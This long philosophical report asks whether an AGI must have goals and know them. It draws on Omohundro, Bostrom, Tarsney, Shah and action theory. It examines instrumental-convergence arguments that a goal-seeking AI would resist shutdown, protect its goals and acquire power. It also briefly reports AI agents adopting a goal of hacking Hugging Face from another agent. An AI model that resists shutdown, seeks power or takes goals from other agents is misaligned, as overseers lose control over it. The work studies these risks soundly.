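# Must an Intelligent Agent Have Goals and Understand Them?

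## The claim that intelligent agents must have goals and know them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do the broad range of cognitive work that humans do, at their level or above. This definition does not mention goals, but people who debate how an AGI would behave often assume that it would have goals and know what they are. They tend to make this assumption early and defend it little, because it seems to follow from the word "agent" or "intelligent" and so to need no evidence.

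Written out, the reasoning has five steps:

1. An agent does something only because it has a goal.
2. An AGI does things.
3. So an AGI has goals.
4. A sufficiently intelligent system understands whatever matters to its actions, itself included.
5. So an AGI understands its own goals.

Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions. Step 5 depends on step 3 as well as step 4, because a system without goals has none to understand. Step 5 also depends on two assumptions that usually go unstated: that an AGI is intelligent enough for step 4 to apply to it, and that its goals are among the things that matter to its actions.

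Both halves of the argument appear in an early form in a March 2008 conference talk. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, which makes step 3 true by definition. He also argued for something like step 5, because a system about to rewrite its own software could accidentally change its goals and then behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. It will therefore want to model itself carefully and work out what its goals are. Omohundro allowed that the goals might at first be implicit in an algorithm. On his account, a system has a motive to acquire self-knowledge, which is a weaker claim than that intelligence brings it automatically.

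Opinions differ widely on how capability relates to goals. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, finds it "almost tautological" that a system good at long and difficult tasks will behave as though it wants things. Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, holds that a system can reason, plan and solve problems at a high level without any autonomous goals.

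### Some vocabulary

An agent here is a system that selects actions which affect its surroundings. Many writers use a more demanding definition. *Decomposing Agency* lists four features that agents generally have: goals, the capacity to act, an understanding of the situation and the capacity to plan. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that act in whatever ways they believe will best achieve those goals.

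If having goals is part of the definition of an agent, premise 1 can hardly be false. But premise 2 then makes a stronger claim, that an AGI must be an agent in this thick sense and not just something that does things. Tarsney calls it "not at all obvious" that every AI system with sufficient cognitive capabilities must be such an agent. The thin definition keeps the question of whether agents must have goals explicit.

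Some people prefer to talk about transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on society comparable to the industrial revolution's. Because the term is defined by consequences, a large collection of separate tools could qualify, even if no single tool could do everything a human can.

Suppose a traveller asks an AI system to book a flight from Berlin to Lisbon on Friday for under 200 euros. The system's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation. For example, when it sees a fare of 180 euros, it might open the booking page with probability 0.9 and keep searching with probability 0.1. Anything that selects actions has a policy, even a thermostat, so we can't infer whether a system has goals from the fact that it has a policy.

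A reward function is the rule that scores outcomes during training. Developers might give one point for a booking that matches the request and zero for anything else, and the training process then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that an agent prefers the outcome with the higher number. An expected utility maximiser weights each of those numbers by its probability and picks the action with the highest total:

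$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ an outcome, and $u(o)$ the utility of that outcome. Suppose the right flight has utility 1, no flight 0.4 and the wrong flight 0, and a website books the right flight seven times in ten and the wrong one otherwise. Using the website has an expected utility of 0.7, more than the 0.4 from not booking, so the maximiser uses it.

People often confuse reward functions with utility functions, which look alike on paper. A reward function is part of the training process, while a utility function, if there is one, belongs to the agent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, warns that a system trained to maximise a reward function often does not adopt that function as its own utility function, especially when people use the system in a different environment from the one in which it learned. So training a system with an explicit objective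 does not establish that the system has that objective, or any other.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The traveller may want to see her sister for its own sake and want the seat to Lisbon only to get to her.

### Four kinds of goal in one booking

An observer sees the system compare fares, try again when the payment page fails, and stop once a confirmation arrives. The observer can predict most of this by supposing that its goal is to book a cheap seat to Lisbon. This is an attributed goal, one that an observer can ascribe to the system from its behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. Levine describes an old, reflexive objection that software cannot have goals and that the goal belongs solely to the human operator. He thinks this is right for calculators, but points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even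 its operator asks what it was trying to do.

Now suppose that engineers look inside the system and find a state that stands for "Lisbon on Friday". When they change it to stand for "Porto on Friday", the system books Porto. This would be good evidence of a represented goal, which is a goal encoded inside the system that causes it to choose as it does. The observer at the screen could not have been sure of this, because a long enough list of reflexes, with no state that stands for Lisbon, might have produced the same clicks. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests by intervention to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one.

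The traveller's request is an assigned goal, which someone or something outside the system supplies for one task. Tarsney describes most current "language agents" as working this way. A user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and revises it as feedback comes in. An AI can also supply the goal. Levine reports that in July 2026 an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and they adopted it.

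Suppose, finally, that the system nudges travellers towards one airline, whatever they asked for. It does this for thousands of customers, and also when someone asks it to plan a conference or check an expense claim, though no prompt mentions the airline. This would be a standing goal, one that a system keeps across tasks and contexts without being given it again. Standing goals can be benign. For example, a system might protect its users' privacy in every task without being asked.

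The same goal can carry several of these labels. The request for a seat to Lisbon starts as an assigned goal and may become a represented one if the system encodes it and acts on it. The system might instead choose its actions to reach a confirmation page for any flight, even though the prompt specifies Lisbon. A standing preference for an airline might be only an attributed goal until somebody finds the mechanism behind it.

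### What depends on the claim

The assumption that AGI will have goals matters most in arguments that capable AI would protect itself and gather power. The standard source for these arguments is philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

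Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future has a reason to preserve itself, even if it places no value on its survival as such, because if it is still around later, it can often do something then to make the goal more likely to be achieved. He argues similarly that the agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal, because it is more likely to work for that goal in the future if it still has it. An agent also has a reason to acquire resources that would help it achieve its goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system with the goal of proving theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing.

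Each of these arguments starts from the assumption that the agent already has a goal. Bales and colleagues point this out and add that the assumption may deserve further scrutiny. They make the same point about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the companion claim that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be.

Tarsney's mathematical treatment of convergence builds in the assumption that an agent has goals. To model ignorance about what an agent wants, he draws its utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption". In a simple case with three outcomes, an agent can shut down, which leads to X, or stay on and then choose between Y and Z. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility, and the agent stays on whenever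 the best one is Y or Z, so (leaving ties aside) it stays on with probability two-thirds. That probability rises if staying on gives the agent more outcomes to choose from. The random draw varies what the agent wants but not whether it wants anything, because every draw produces a utility function and an agent that maximises it.

Drexler accepts that convergence arguments are correct given their conditions, but complains that many discussions apply them to any sufficiently intelligent system. For example, *Institutional AI* (2026) has a section with a heading about why "capable systems" develop self-preservation goals, but the section opens with a claim about "capable goal-seeking systems". Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) announces drives that will appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", then starts the argument from goal-seeking ones. Leaving out "goal-seeking"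 is harmless shorthand if steps 1 to 3 are sound, since every AGI is then a goal-seeking system. If they are not, the shorthand hides the premise that most needs support.

Step 5 also matters here, mainly for goal preservation, because an agent that cannot tell what its final goals are will have difficulty protecting them. Bostrom himself suggests that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift because they do not know precisely what those goals are.

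An agent's reason to preserve itself also depends on the kind of goal it has. A system assigned to book one flight has some reason to keep running until the confirmation arrives, but no obvious reason afterwards. A standing goal that extends years ahead gives a system a lasting reason to keep running. So showing that an AGI has goals is not enough to show that it would try to preserve itself long term.

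Showing that an agent has a suitable goal does not establish that it would behave dangerously. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that a prediction of catastrophe requires showing that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. By contrast, *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an AGI guided by rules of thumb that vary with context, and so not coherently maximising anything, might still recognise that power is useful and seek too much of it. If that is right, convergence arguments need a weaker condition than Tarsney's formal version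 suggests, though such an AGI still has ends for which power is useful.

### When premise 1 is true too cheaply

Premise 1 is irrefutable if "goal" means any goal that an observer attributes to an agent after seeing its behaviour. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that even a robot that constantly twitches can be modelled as an expected utility maximiser, by assigning utility 1 to histories in which it twitches at every moment and 0 to all others. In this sense, every agent, including an AGI, has a goal in everything it does.

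When this goal is applied to the three-outcome case, whatever the system does is optimal under some utility function. Shutting down fits a function that ranks X highest, and staying on to pick Y fits one that ranks Y highest. The two-thirds probability no longer follows, because it depended on the agent having a utility function that was settled before the choice and produced it. A function fitted afterwards can't be used to predict whether the system will resist being switched off.

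*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from the research project AI Impacts, argues that since not all behaviour implies dire risk to humanity, a concept of goal-directedness that is consistent with any behaviour cannot imply such risk either. Goal-directedness here means the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around a goal. Someone who defends premise 1 using a sense of "goal" that fits any behaviour, and then uses step 3 to conclude that an AGI would fight to preserve itself, has changed the meaning of "goal" halfway through.

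Premise 1 could still be true, because "goal" can be read in ways that have more content. Suppose the booking system still gets its traveller to Lisbon when the airline's website crashes, her card fails and the first flight is cancelled. Calling Lisbon its goal then rules out most policies, which would have left her in Berlin, and helps predict what the system will do when something else goes wrong. The claim that the system represents this goal has even more content, because the representation would explain the system's persistence. Bostrom's condition is met for every AGI only if premise 1 is true of goals like these, and of goals that last beyond a single booking. It may well be, but the thin definition of an agent does not guarantee it.

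## Does every action have a goal?

Premise 1, that an agent does something only because it has a goal, is an old idea. Aristotle held that nature, as well as intellect, acts for an end, and in the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas argued that every agent does. Philosophers of action today mostly defend a narrower claim about what people do intentionally. Premise 1 covers everything an agent does, so the cases that the narrower claim leaves out matter too.

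### Aquinas and the arrow

Aquinas gives his argument in a few lines of *Man's Ultimate End*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. An agent that acts produces a definite effect. Fire heats things, for example.
2. Unless something fixes an agent on some effect, it will not do this rather than that.
3. So something fixes every agent that acts on a definite effect.
4. That effect has the character of an end.
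5. So every agent acts for an end.

In *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence*, Aquinas defends step 2 by considering an agent that is indifferent to all results. He thinks it would have no more tendency to do one thing than another, so it could not act until something determined which thing it would do.

Step 2 is plausible if it means only that something explains why one thing happened and not another. But the explanation does not have to be a goal. Suppose Rosa wants tomato soup, finds two identical tins on the shelf and takes the left one. Something determined which tin she took, perhaps which hand was free. Her goal explains why she took a tin of tomato soup, but not why she took the left one. So step 4 is false if an "end" is something the agent is after.

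Step 4 holds if an "end" is just whatever definite effect the agent produces. In a note to Aquinas's *That every Agent acts to some End*, a chapter of the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, one English translator asks what the end of a snowflake's path is. He guesses that Aquinas would have named the proper place of water, between air and earth, but he finds a "more scientific answer" in the chapter's claim that every agent tends to some definite effect. The snowflake's end is then wherever it lands. Wind and gravity already explain why it lands there, so calling the spot its goal adds nothing.

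In another argument, Aquinas observes that we find fault only with things that are for the sake of an end, and only when they fall short of it. We blame a physician, but not a builder, for failing to heal a patient. An end in this more specific sense is something an agent can miss, as an arrow can miss its target. The place where a snowflake happens to land isn't an end in this sense, because the snowflake can't miss it.

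In *Man's Ultimate End*, Aquinas distinguishes things that move themselves towards an end, as people do, from things that something else directs, as an archer directs an arrow. The arrow has a target only because the archer chose one. Aquinas thinks God directs everything in nature that lacks reason in the same way. He adds that a person who acts at someone else's command need not know what the end is.

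In this report's terms, hitting the target is a represented goal of the archer and at most an attributed goal of the arrow. Someone who shares Aquinas's theology can say that every effect in nature serves somebody's goal. Without that theology, knowing that something reliably produces a definite effect isn't enough to tell whether anyone, including the thing itself, was aiming at it.

Aquinas argues separately that all human actions are for an end. He counts an action as human only if it comes from a deliberate act of will, and the will is always directed at some end. He considers the objection that a man may stroke his beard while thinking hard about something else. He answers that this is an "act of a man", not a human action, and that it has only a sort of imagined end. This reply saves the claim by narrowing what counts as an action, and modern philosophers have often made the same move.

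### Opening a window

Donald Davidson's 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* is the usual starting point for the modern version. Davidson argued that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind. He called the attitude a pro-attitude, a term he used for anything from passing urges to lifelong moral convictions. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, explains that Davidson called the attitude and the belief together a "primary reason" and held that primary reasons cause actions.

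Davidson thought the reasons we act on must cause our actions, because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. A woman who wants more exercise might cycle to work only because her car has broken down. Her wish for exercise fits what she did but didn't cause it. If Davidson is right, an observer who finds a goal that fits an action may not have found the goal that explains it.

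A desire and a belief can cause a movement without making it an action done for a goal. Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and who believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause his hand to open, but he doesn't open it in order to drop the man. The goal has to cause the action in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what that way is.

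Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gives the best-known precise version of the idea. The theory is named after David Hume, who thought that reason alone could never move anyone to act. On Smith's definition, a person's motivating reason to do one thing consists of a desire to do another and a suitably related belief that she would do the second if she did the first.

Suppose Rosa gets up from her desk and opens the window. Here φ is opening the window and ψ is cooling the room. She wants to cool the room and believes that she would cool it by opening the window. If she had still wanted to cool the room but thought it was hotter outside, she might have drawn the blind. She would have stayed in her chair if she had liked the heat, even if she still believed that opening the window would cool the room.

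A motivating reason does not have to be a good one. Smith (1988) describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. His desire and belief explain why he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, although he has good reason not to.

Smith's argument that a desire must be involved turns on what philosophers call direction of fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to statements, which are true if they match the world, and desires to commands, which someone fulfils by making the world match them. If Rosa believes that the room is cool and then reads 28 degrees on the thermometer, her belief will normally give way. Her desire for a cool room will not. It will persist and dispose her to do something about the temperature. Smith's argument is then short:

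1. Anyone with a motivating reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.
4. So anyone with a motivating reason has a desire.

Critics have mostly attacked the use of direction of fit. "Must fit" can mean either that the world ought to match our desires or that desires tend to make the world match them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little sign of a consensus. Wiest, in the student journal *Aporia*, points out that anyone who defines a goal-directed state by this direction of fit has in effect defined it as a desire. Others argue that a judgment can move people by itself. For example, Rosa might visit her aunt because she judges that she ought to, without any prior desire to see her or to do her duty.

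Premise 1 is compatible with most of this. If Rosa's judgment alone moves her to go to her aunt's, she still has a goal when she sets out, which is to visit her aunt. Humeans and their opponents disagree mainly about which state of mind supplies the goal, whereas premise 1 requires only that something does. Premise 1 depends on the first step of Smith's argument, and an opponent who thinks that judgments can set goals need not deny that step.

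The first step may be true only by definition, though. In *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009), Smith describes Humeans as holding that actions are bodily movements suitably caused by a desire and a belief, and that movements caused in some other way "merely happen to agents". On this view, a movement without a goal would not count as an action, so nobody could find an action that lacks one.

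### Nagel's objection

Thomas Nagel accepted that there is a desire behind every intentional act, but in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) he denied that this explains much. Some desires, like hunger, come over us, while others are motivated, meaning that they result from reasons and deliberation. When a hungry man finds nothing in the refrigerator and decides to go shopping, his hunger and the empty refrigerator explain why he wants to go.

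Nagel argued that when someone intentionally pursues a goal, the pursuit alone entitles us to say that they want it. Suppose Rosa expects to move to Rome next year, sees that she will need Italian there, and signs up for lessons. We can say that she wants to be able to speak Italian in Rome. On Nagel's view, this desire may be nothing more than the fact that her future needs move her now. In that case, the desire follows from her being moved, so it can't explain why those needs can move her. His argument about motivation resembles the formal point that any behaviour fits some utility function.

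The objection is to the claim that an agent acts *because* it has a goal. Nagel could still accept that an agent has a goal whenever it acts.

A Humean could easily end up defending the trivial version. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* observes that philosophers often use "desire" in a technical sense, for any mental state that motivates. In that sense, every motivated action involves a desire by definition.

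There are two ways to make the claim substantive again. Sinhababu (2009) adds that reasoning can give someone a new desire only if it starts from a desire they already have. This could be false, and Nagel thought it was. The hungry shopper fits it well, because his desire to go shopping comes from his hunger. To explain Rosa's Italian lessons, Sinhababu has to find an earlier desire there too, such as wanting her future self to get by. Nagel would say it is enough for her to recognise that her future needs are hers.

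A Humean can also ask what else the desire would lead Rosa to do. If she finds another teacher when hers falls ill, buys a grammar book, and switches to Portuguese when the job moves to Lisbon, then ascribing the desire to her let us predict things that we couldn't have predicted from the first lesson alone. This is true whether reasoning or appetite produced the desire. So Nagel's worry has much less force against a goal that shows up in many different actions than against one ascribed from a single act, but many of the hardest cases for premise 1 are single acts.

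### Doodles and drumming fingers

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If we ask Rosa why she is doodling in a meeting, she may answer "for no particular reason". Anscombe thought that the question still applies in such cases, just as the question of how much money I have in my pocket still applies when the answer is "none". So Rosa's doodling is intentional, even though she has no further purpose in doing it.

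Davidson replied that people who say they acted "for no reason" usually mean that they had no *further* reason, beyond wanting to do it. Aquinas had similarly said that contemplation and some kinds of play are themselves ends. This is a fair reply, since it would be odd to insist that a man who plays purely for pleasure must be after something else. But the goal in such cases is hardly distinct from the action. If we ask why Rosa is doodling and hear that her goal is to doodle, we learn little more than that she isn't bored, nervous or sketching a design for a client.

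Now suppose Rosa drums her fingers on the table and notices only when a colleague glares at her. She can't say she did it for no particular reason, because she didn't know she was doing it. For Anscombe, the answer "I didn't know I was doing it" does refuse the question "Why?", so the drumming was not intentional. A defender of the standard account can agree and class the drumming with Aquinas's beard-stroking.

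But unlike hiccuping, drumming her fingers is something Rosa can stop as soon as she notices, and in an ordinary sense it is something she did. McGinn gives a harder example, sleepwalking, in *Action Explanation*. He thinks it is clearly an action, and asks where the necessary beliefs and desires are. He concludes that nobody has a good theory of how to explain actions, and that we can safely say only that the will produces some of our movements and not others. Even someone less pessimistic than McGinn could accept that these examples raise a difficulty for premise 1, since it is about whatever an agent *does*.

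The defender could try to find a hidden desire instead. On the simplest theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. To avoid this result, many philosophers require that a person be disposed to take *whatever* actions she believes are likely to bring the thing about. The woman who stutters has no such disposition to stutter, and Rosa probably has none to keep drumming. If someone moved the table away, Rosa would not look for another.

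### Habits

Rosa drives to work on weekdays. On Saturday she sets out for the beach but turns towards the office at the usual junction. She makes the turn skilfully, though it takes her away from the only place she is trying to reach, and she may not notice it for a mile.

In *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, Pineda-Oliva (2021) describes a habit he picked up as a child of pacing whenever he answers the phone. He explains that a specific stimulus triggers a habit and the same behaviour always follows. Desires are more flexible. His desire to visit Canada, for example, might show itself in many circumstances and lead him to do many different things. He leaves open whether habits have goals, because this depends on how we define a goal, but he allows that they may have ones specific to the action, such as pacing. The thesis *Habits in Action* argues that when we act from habit,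 we often don't act for reasons, even though we act rationally.

A defender of premise 1 can point out that Rosa acquired the habit of turning at the junction because it used to get her to work, and she wanted to get to work. Some theories define a desire by its function, or what it is for, so it can have a purpose without producing the right result every time. More generally, Butterfill (2001) argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that people do some purposive actions without being aware of any reasons for them, and others because they are aware of reasons, and that these need different kinds of explanation.

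I think the appeal to history correctly gives the turn at the junction a purpose. But according to premise 1, an agent acts because it *has* a goal, and on Saturday morning Rosa does not have the goal of getting to the office.

### Gouging a photograph

In *Arational Actions* (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse describes Jane, who in a wave of hatred for Joan tears at Joan's photograph and gouges out the eyes. People also kick doors that won't shut, or jump up and down for joy. Hursthouse calls such actions arational. They are intentional, but people do them in the grip of an emotion and not to achieve anything. She accepts that Jane wants to gouge the photograph, but objects that no suitable belief goes with the desire, since Jane doesn't think she is hurting Joan.

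Smith replied in 1998 that Jane wants to scratch out the eyes in the photograph and believes that she can do it by moving her nails in a certain way. On his view, her hatred explains why she has such an odd desire. Bloom argues in *Aporia* that arational actions either fit Davidson's formula or are unintentional. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* rejects the Humean reply, arguing that pairs of beliefs and desires are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions. It treats emotions as a source of motivation in their own right.

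Smith's reply does give Jane a goal, and the goal has some content, since she might well take the photograph out of its frame if it were behind glass. But her hatred provides nearly all of the explanation. Someone who knew only that Jane had the goal of damaging a photograph could not explain why it had to be Joan's, or why Jane will have lost interest by the evening.

### The man who turns on radios

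Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. He doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. The disposition is "basic rather than instrumental". Quinn thought that this state neither gives him a reason to turn on radios nor makes sense of his doing so. Critics of the Humean theory conclude that a disposition to act is not enough for a desire.

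Pineda-Oliva thinks that the man does desire to turn on radios. People sometimes follow a bird's flight with no further purpose, and we accept that they want to. He suggests changing the case so that the man is disposed to be in noisy places. On entering a quiet room, he turns on a radio, opens the window to let in traffic noise or starts to sing. Most people would readily say that this man has a goal. If the original man protests that he detests turning on radios, Pineda-Oliva compares him to a drug addict who detests taking drugs. Both have a desire that they also desire not to have.

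The noisy version is convincing largely because the man has several ways of making a noise and chooses among them. Quinn doesn't make clear whether his own man would choose among ways of turning on a radio. If he would plug in a radio that was unplugged, or borrow batteries for it, we would naturally say he has the goal of getting radios turned on. But if his hand just goes to the switch whenever he sees a radio, he has something closer to a tic.

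Either way, Quinn's question about reasons is separate from premise 1. Aquinas held that every agent acts for a good as well as for an end, and many later philosophers have thought that to want something is to see some good in it. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square" who does nothing intentionally unless he sees something desirable in it. A defender of premise 1 can give up that picture of agents, since the man with the radios may have a goal that he sees no good in.

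### One goal per action

If a goal is just a definite effect, Premise 1 is true of everything any agent does. But it then also applies to snowflakes, and we can't use it to predict anything we didn't already know from the effect.

It is also true, or very nearly, that every intentional action has a goal if a goal is whatever the agent is trying to do, including the action itself. Goals in this sense help us predict some behavior. If Rosa's pen runs dry in the middle of a doodle, she will probably shake it or pick up another, because she is guiding what she does. But this kind of goal gives us no reason to expect her to look for more paper if she runs out. The definition also leaves out drumming one's fingers, unless we don't count that as an action.

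The predictions become much stronger if a goal is an outcome beyond the action, which the agent pursues based on beliefs about how to achieve it. Rosa will try the blind if the window is stuck, and she will stop once she believes the room is cool. Much human action is like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, the default view among philosophers is that all reasons for action are means-end reasons. But not every action has a goal of this kind. Doodling doesn't, and Jane's attack on the photograph probably doesn't either.

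Even this stronger sense does not give an agent a lasting goal. Every action can have a goal without there being one goal that every action serves, just as everyone has a mother but no one is the mother of everyone. Anscombe thought Aristotle made this sort of mistake when he went from the claim that every chain of purposes stops somewhere to the claim that they all stop at the same place. *Man's Ultimate End* argues separately that there must be an ultimate end and that one person cannot have several at once. Aquinas needed these arguments because Rosa can want a cool room at noon and tomato soup at seven without wanting any one thing all day.

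## Telling a system that has a goal from one that merely fits a goal

Rosa can say what she wanted when she opened the window, although she may be wrong. With many other systems, we have only a record of what they did. Two formal results show how little we can infer about goals from such a record, even when it is complete. Most attempts to do better involve checking whether attributing a goal to the system improves our predictions, and one involves looking for particular abilities inside the system.

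### A utility function for anything

Shah's twitching robot is one case of a construction that works for any policy. Write $h$ for a history, meaning everything the system has observed and done so far, $a$ for its next action, and $\pi(h)$ for the action that its policy picks after that history. Then define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

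A robot that twitches at each of 100 time steps collects 100 points. If it sat still at one step, it would collect 99. No policy can collect more than 100, so the twitching robot maximises $U$. The formula isn't specific to twitching, so the same is true of a thermostat or a chess champion. As AI Impacts points out, others before Shah had observed that any behaviour fits some utility function.

The construction can fail if the run can end early. Suppose the robot's battery dies after step 100 unless it stops twitching at step 40 to plug itself in, which lets it run until step 150. Plugging itself in loses one point and gains 50, so twitching until the battery dies is no longer optimal. We can fix this by awarding no more points once a system departs from the policy. The robot then gets only 39 points if it plugs itself in, so twitching until the battery dies is optimal again.

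But a robot that really maximised its number of twitches would look for a socket when its battery ran low, and perhaps for spare parts. Until then, it would behave just like Shah's robot, so we couldn't tell the two apart by fitting a utility function to their behaviour.

The construction works because $U$ can depend on the whole history. Suppose instead that it could depend only on a snapshot of the world. Then a robot that carries a cup from the table to the shelf and back all day, when it could leave the cut where it is, isn't maximising any score for the cup's position, unless both places score the same. So we could give premise 1 some content by assuming that agents care only about states of the world. Shah objects that we would need a reason to expect an AI system to have such preferences. He thinks there are such reasons, but they come from what people build and how they train it,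 not from the mathematics of utility.

### Wants and mistakes

Shah's construction assumes that a system is perfectly good at getting what it wants. Without this assumption, even more goals fit the same behaviour. Suppose Rosa eats a whole packet of biscuits every evening. She may want the biscuits, or she may want to be healthy but find them hard to resist.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this problem precise. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. "Reward function" here stands for what the person wants, not for a signal in training. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and all of their biases. An observer knows the policy $\pi$ and has to find a pair for which

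$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Inferring a person's planner and reward function from their policy $\pi$ is like being told the product of two numbers and having to work out the numbers. Any reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching Rosa for longer, or in stranger circumstances, would not help.

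Three extreme pairs fit every policy. Let $R_\pi$ give 1 to whatever Rosa does in each situation and 0 to everything else.

- **Fully rational:** Rosa always takes the action with the highest score, and her reward function is $R_\pi$. She wants to do exactly what she does, biscuits included. This is Shah's construction again, with situations in place of histories.
- **Anti-rational:** Rosa always takes the action with the lowest score, and her reward function is $-R_\pi$. She wants to do anything but what she does, and fails every time.
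- **Indifferent:** Rosa's planner produces her policy whatever she wants, and her reward function is 0 everywhere. She wants nothing.

The indifferent pair is a problem for anyone trying to refute premise 1 by watching behaviour, because we can describe any system as having a goal or, just as easily, as having none.

The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they argue that this doesn't help:

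1. Applying $p$ to $R$ takes one short instruction, so any pair that fits Rosa contains a description of her policy. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn a description of her policy into any of the three extreme pairs, so all three are close to the minimum length.
3. A sensible account of Rosa has to include more, such as which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. So it is probably longer.

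The third step is a conjecture, but they support it with evidence about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of the participants would have to include the strength of this effect and the reason it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Even if we rule out the three extremes, we can't use simplicity to tell whether Rosa wants to be healthy and often fails, or wants to be unhealthy and often fails. We can take a sensible pair of planner and reward function, reverse the sign of the reward function, and have the planner aim for the lowest score instead of the highest. The policy stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

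These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which the operations involved are short. Someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible account of Rosa in a single character, but only if they already knew which account was sensible.

People do guess one another's goals, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned them from observation alone.

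The argument about simplicity leaves open the possibility that the shortest description of a policy mentions a goal. For a chess program, that description may well be something like "search for the moves most likely to lead to checkmate". We could put all of this into the planner and set the reward function to 0, and the pair would count as indifferent, but anyone who read the description would find the goal of checkmate in it. So examining a policy's shortest description may be more useful than asking how to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

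### Goals that help us predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we predict what an alarm clock will do using its battery, its circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore those details and predict that it will ring at seven because it is designed to ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, we treat a system as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given those beliefs and desires. We can seldom follow a chess program's calculations, but we can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

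This excludes the utility function that Shah gave his robot, because we can't write the function down without knowing what the robot does. In a reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez suggested two ways in which a goal could be useful for prediction. First, it might save effort. Someone could work out a chess program's next move by hand from its source code, but it is far quicker to ask what they would do if they were trying to win. Second, it might shorten the description. We could predict the twitching robot with a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modelled the whole world, worked out the consequences of every possible movement and chose the movement with the highest utility would be much longer and no more accurate, so by this test the robot is not goal-directed.

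Shah answered that this proves too much. Many people without technical expertise can best model a laptop as pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a strong objection to the first test, since the effort a goal saves depends on what the observer already knows. It is weaker against the second, because the shortest program that predicts a laptop is the same whether or not its owner understands computers. But there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Another reader of Fernandez's reply pointed out a practical difficulty with judging whether an AI design is dangerous this way. To find out whether a goal best predicts the AI's behavior, we would have to work out how the AI behaves, and we could then see directly whether it would deceive us.

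Shah had discussed prediction in an earlier post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, which describes two programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up each position in an enormous table. They make identical moves. If the rules are reversed so that anyone who gets three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anybody. Assuming that a program has the goal of winning therefore predicts how both will play ordinary games, but only how the first will play under the new rules.

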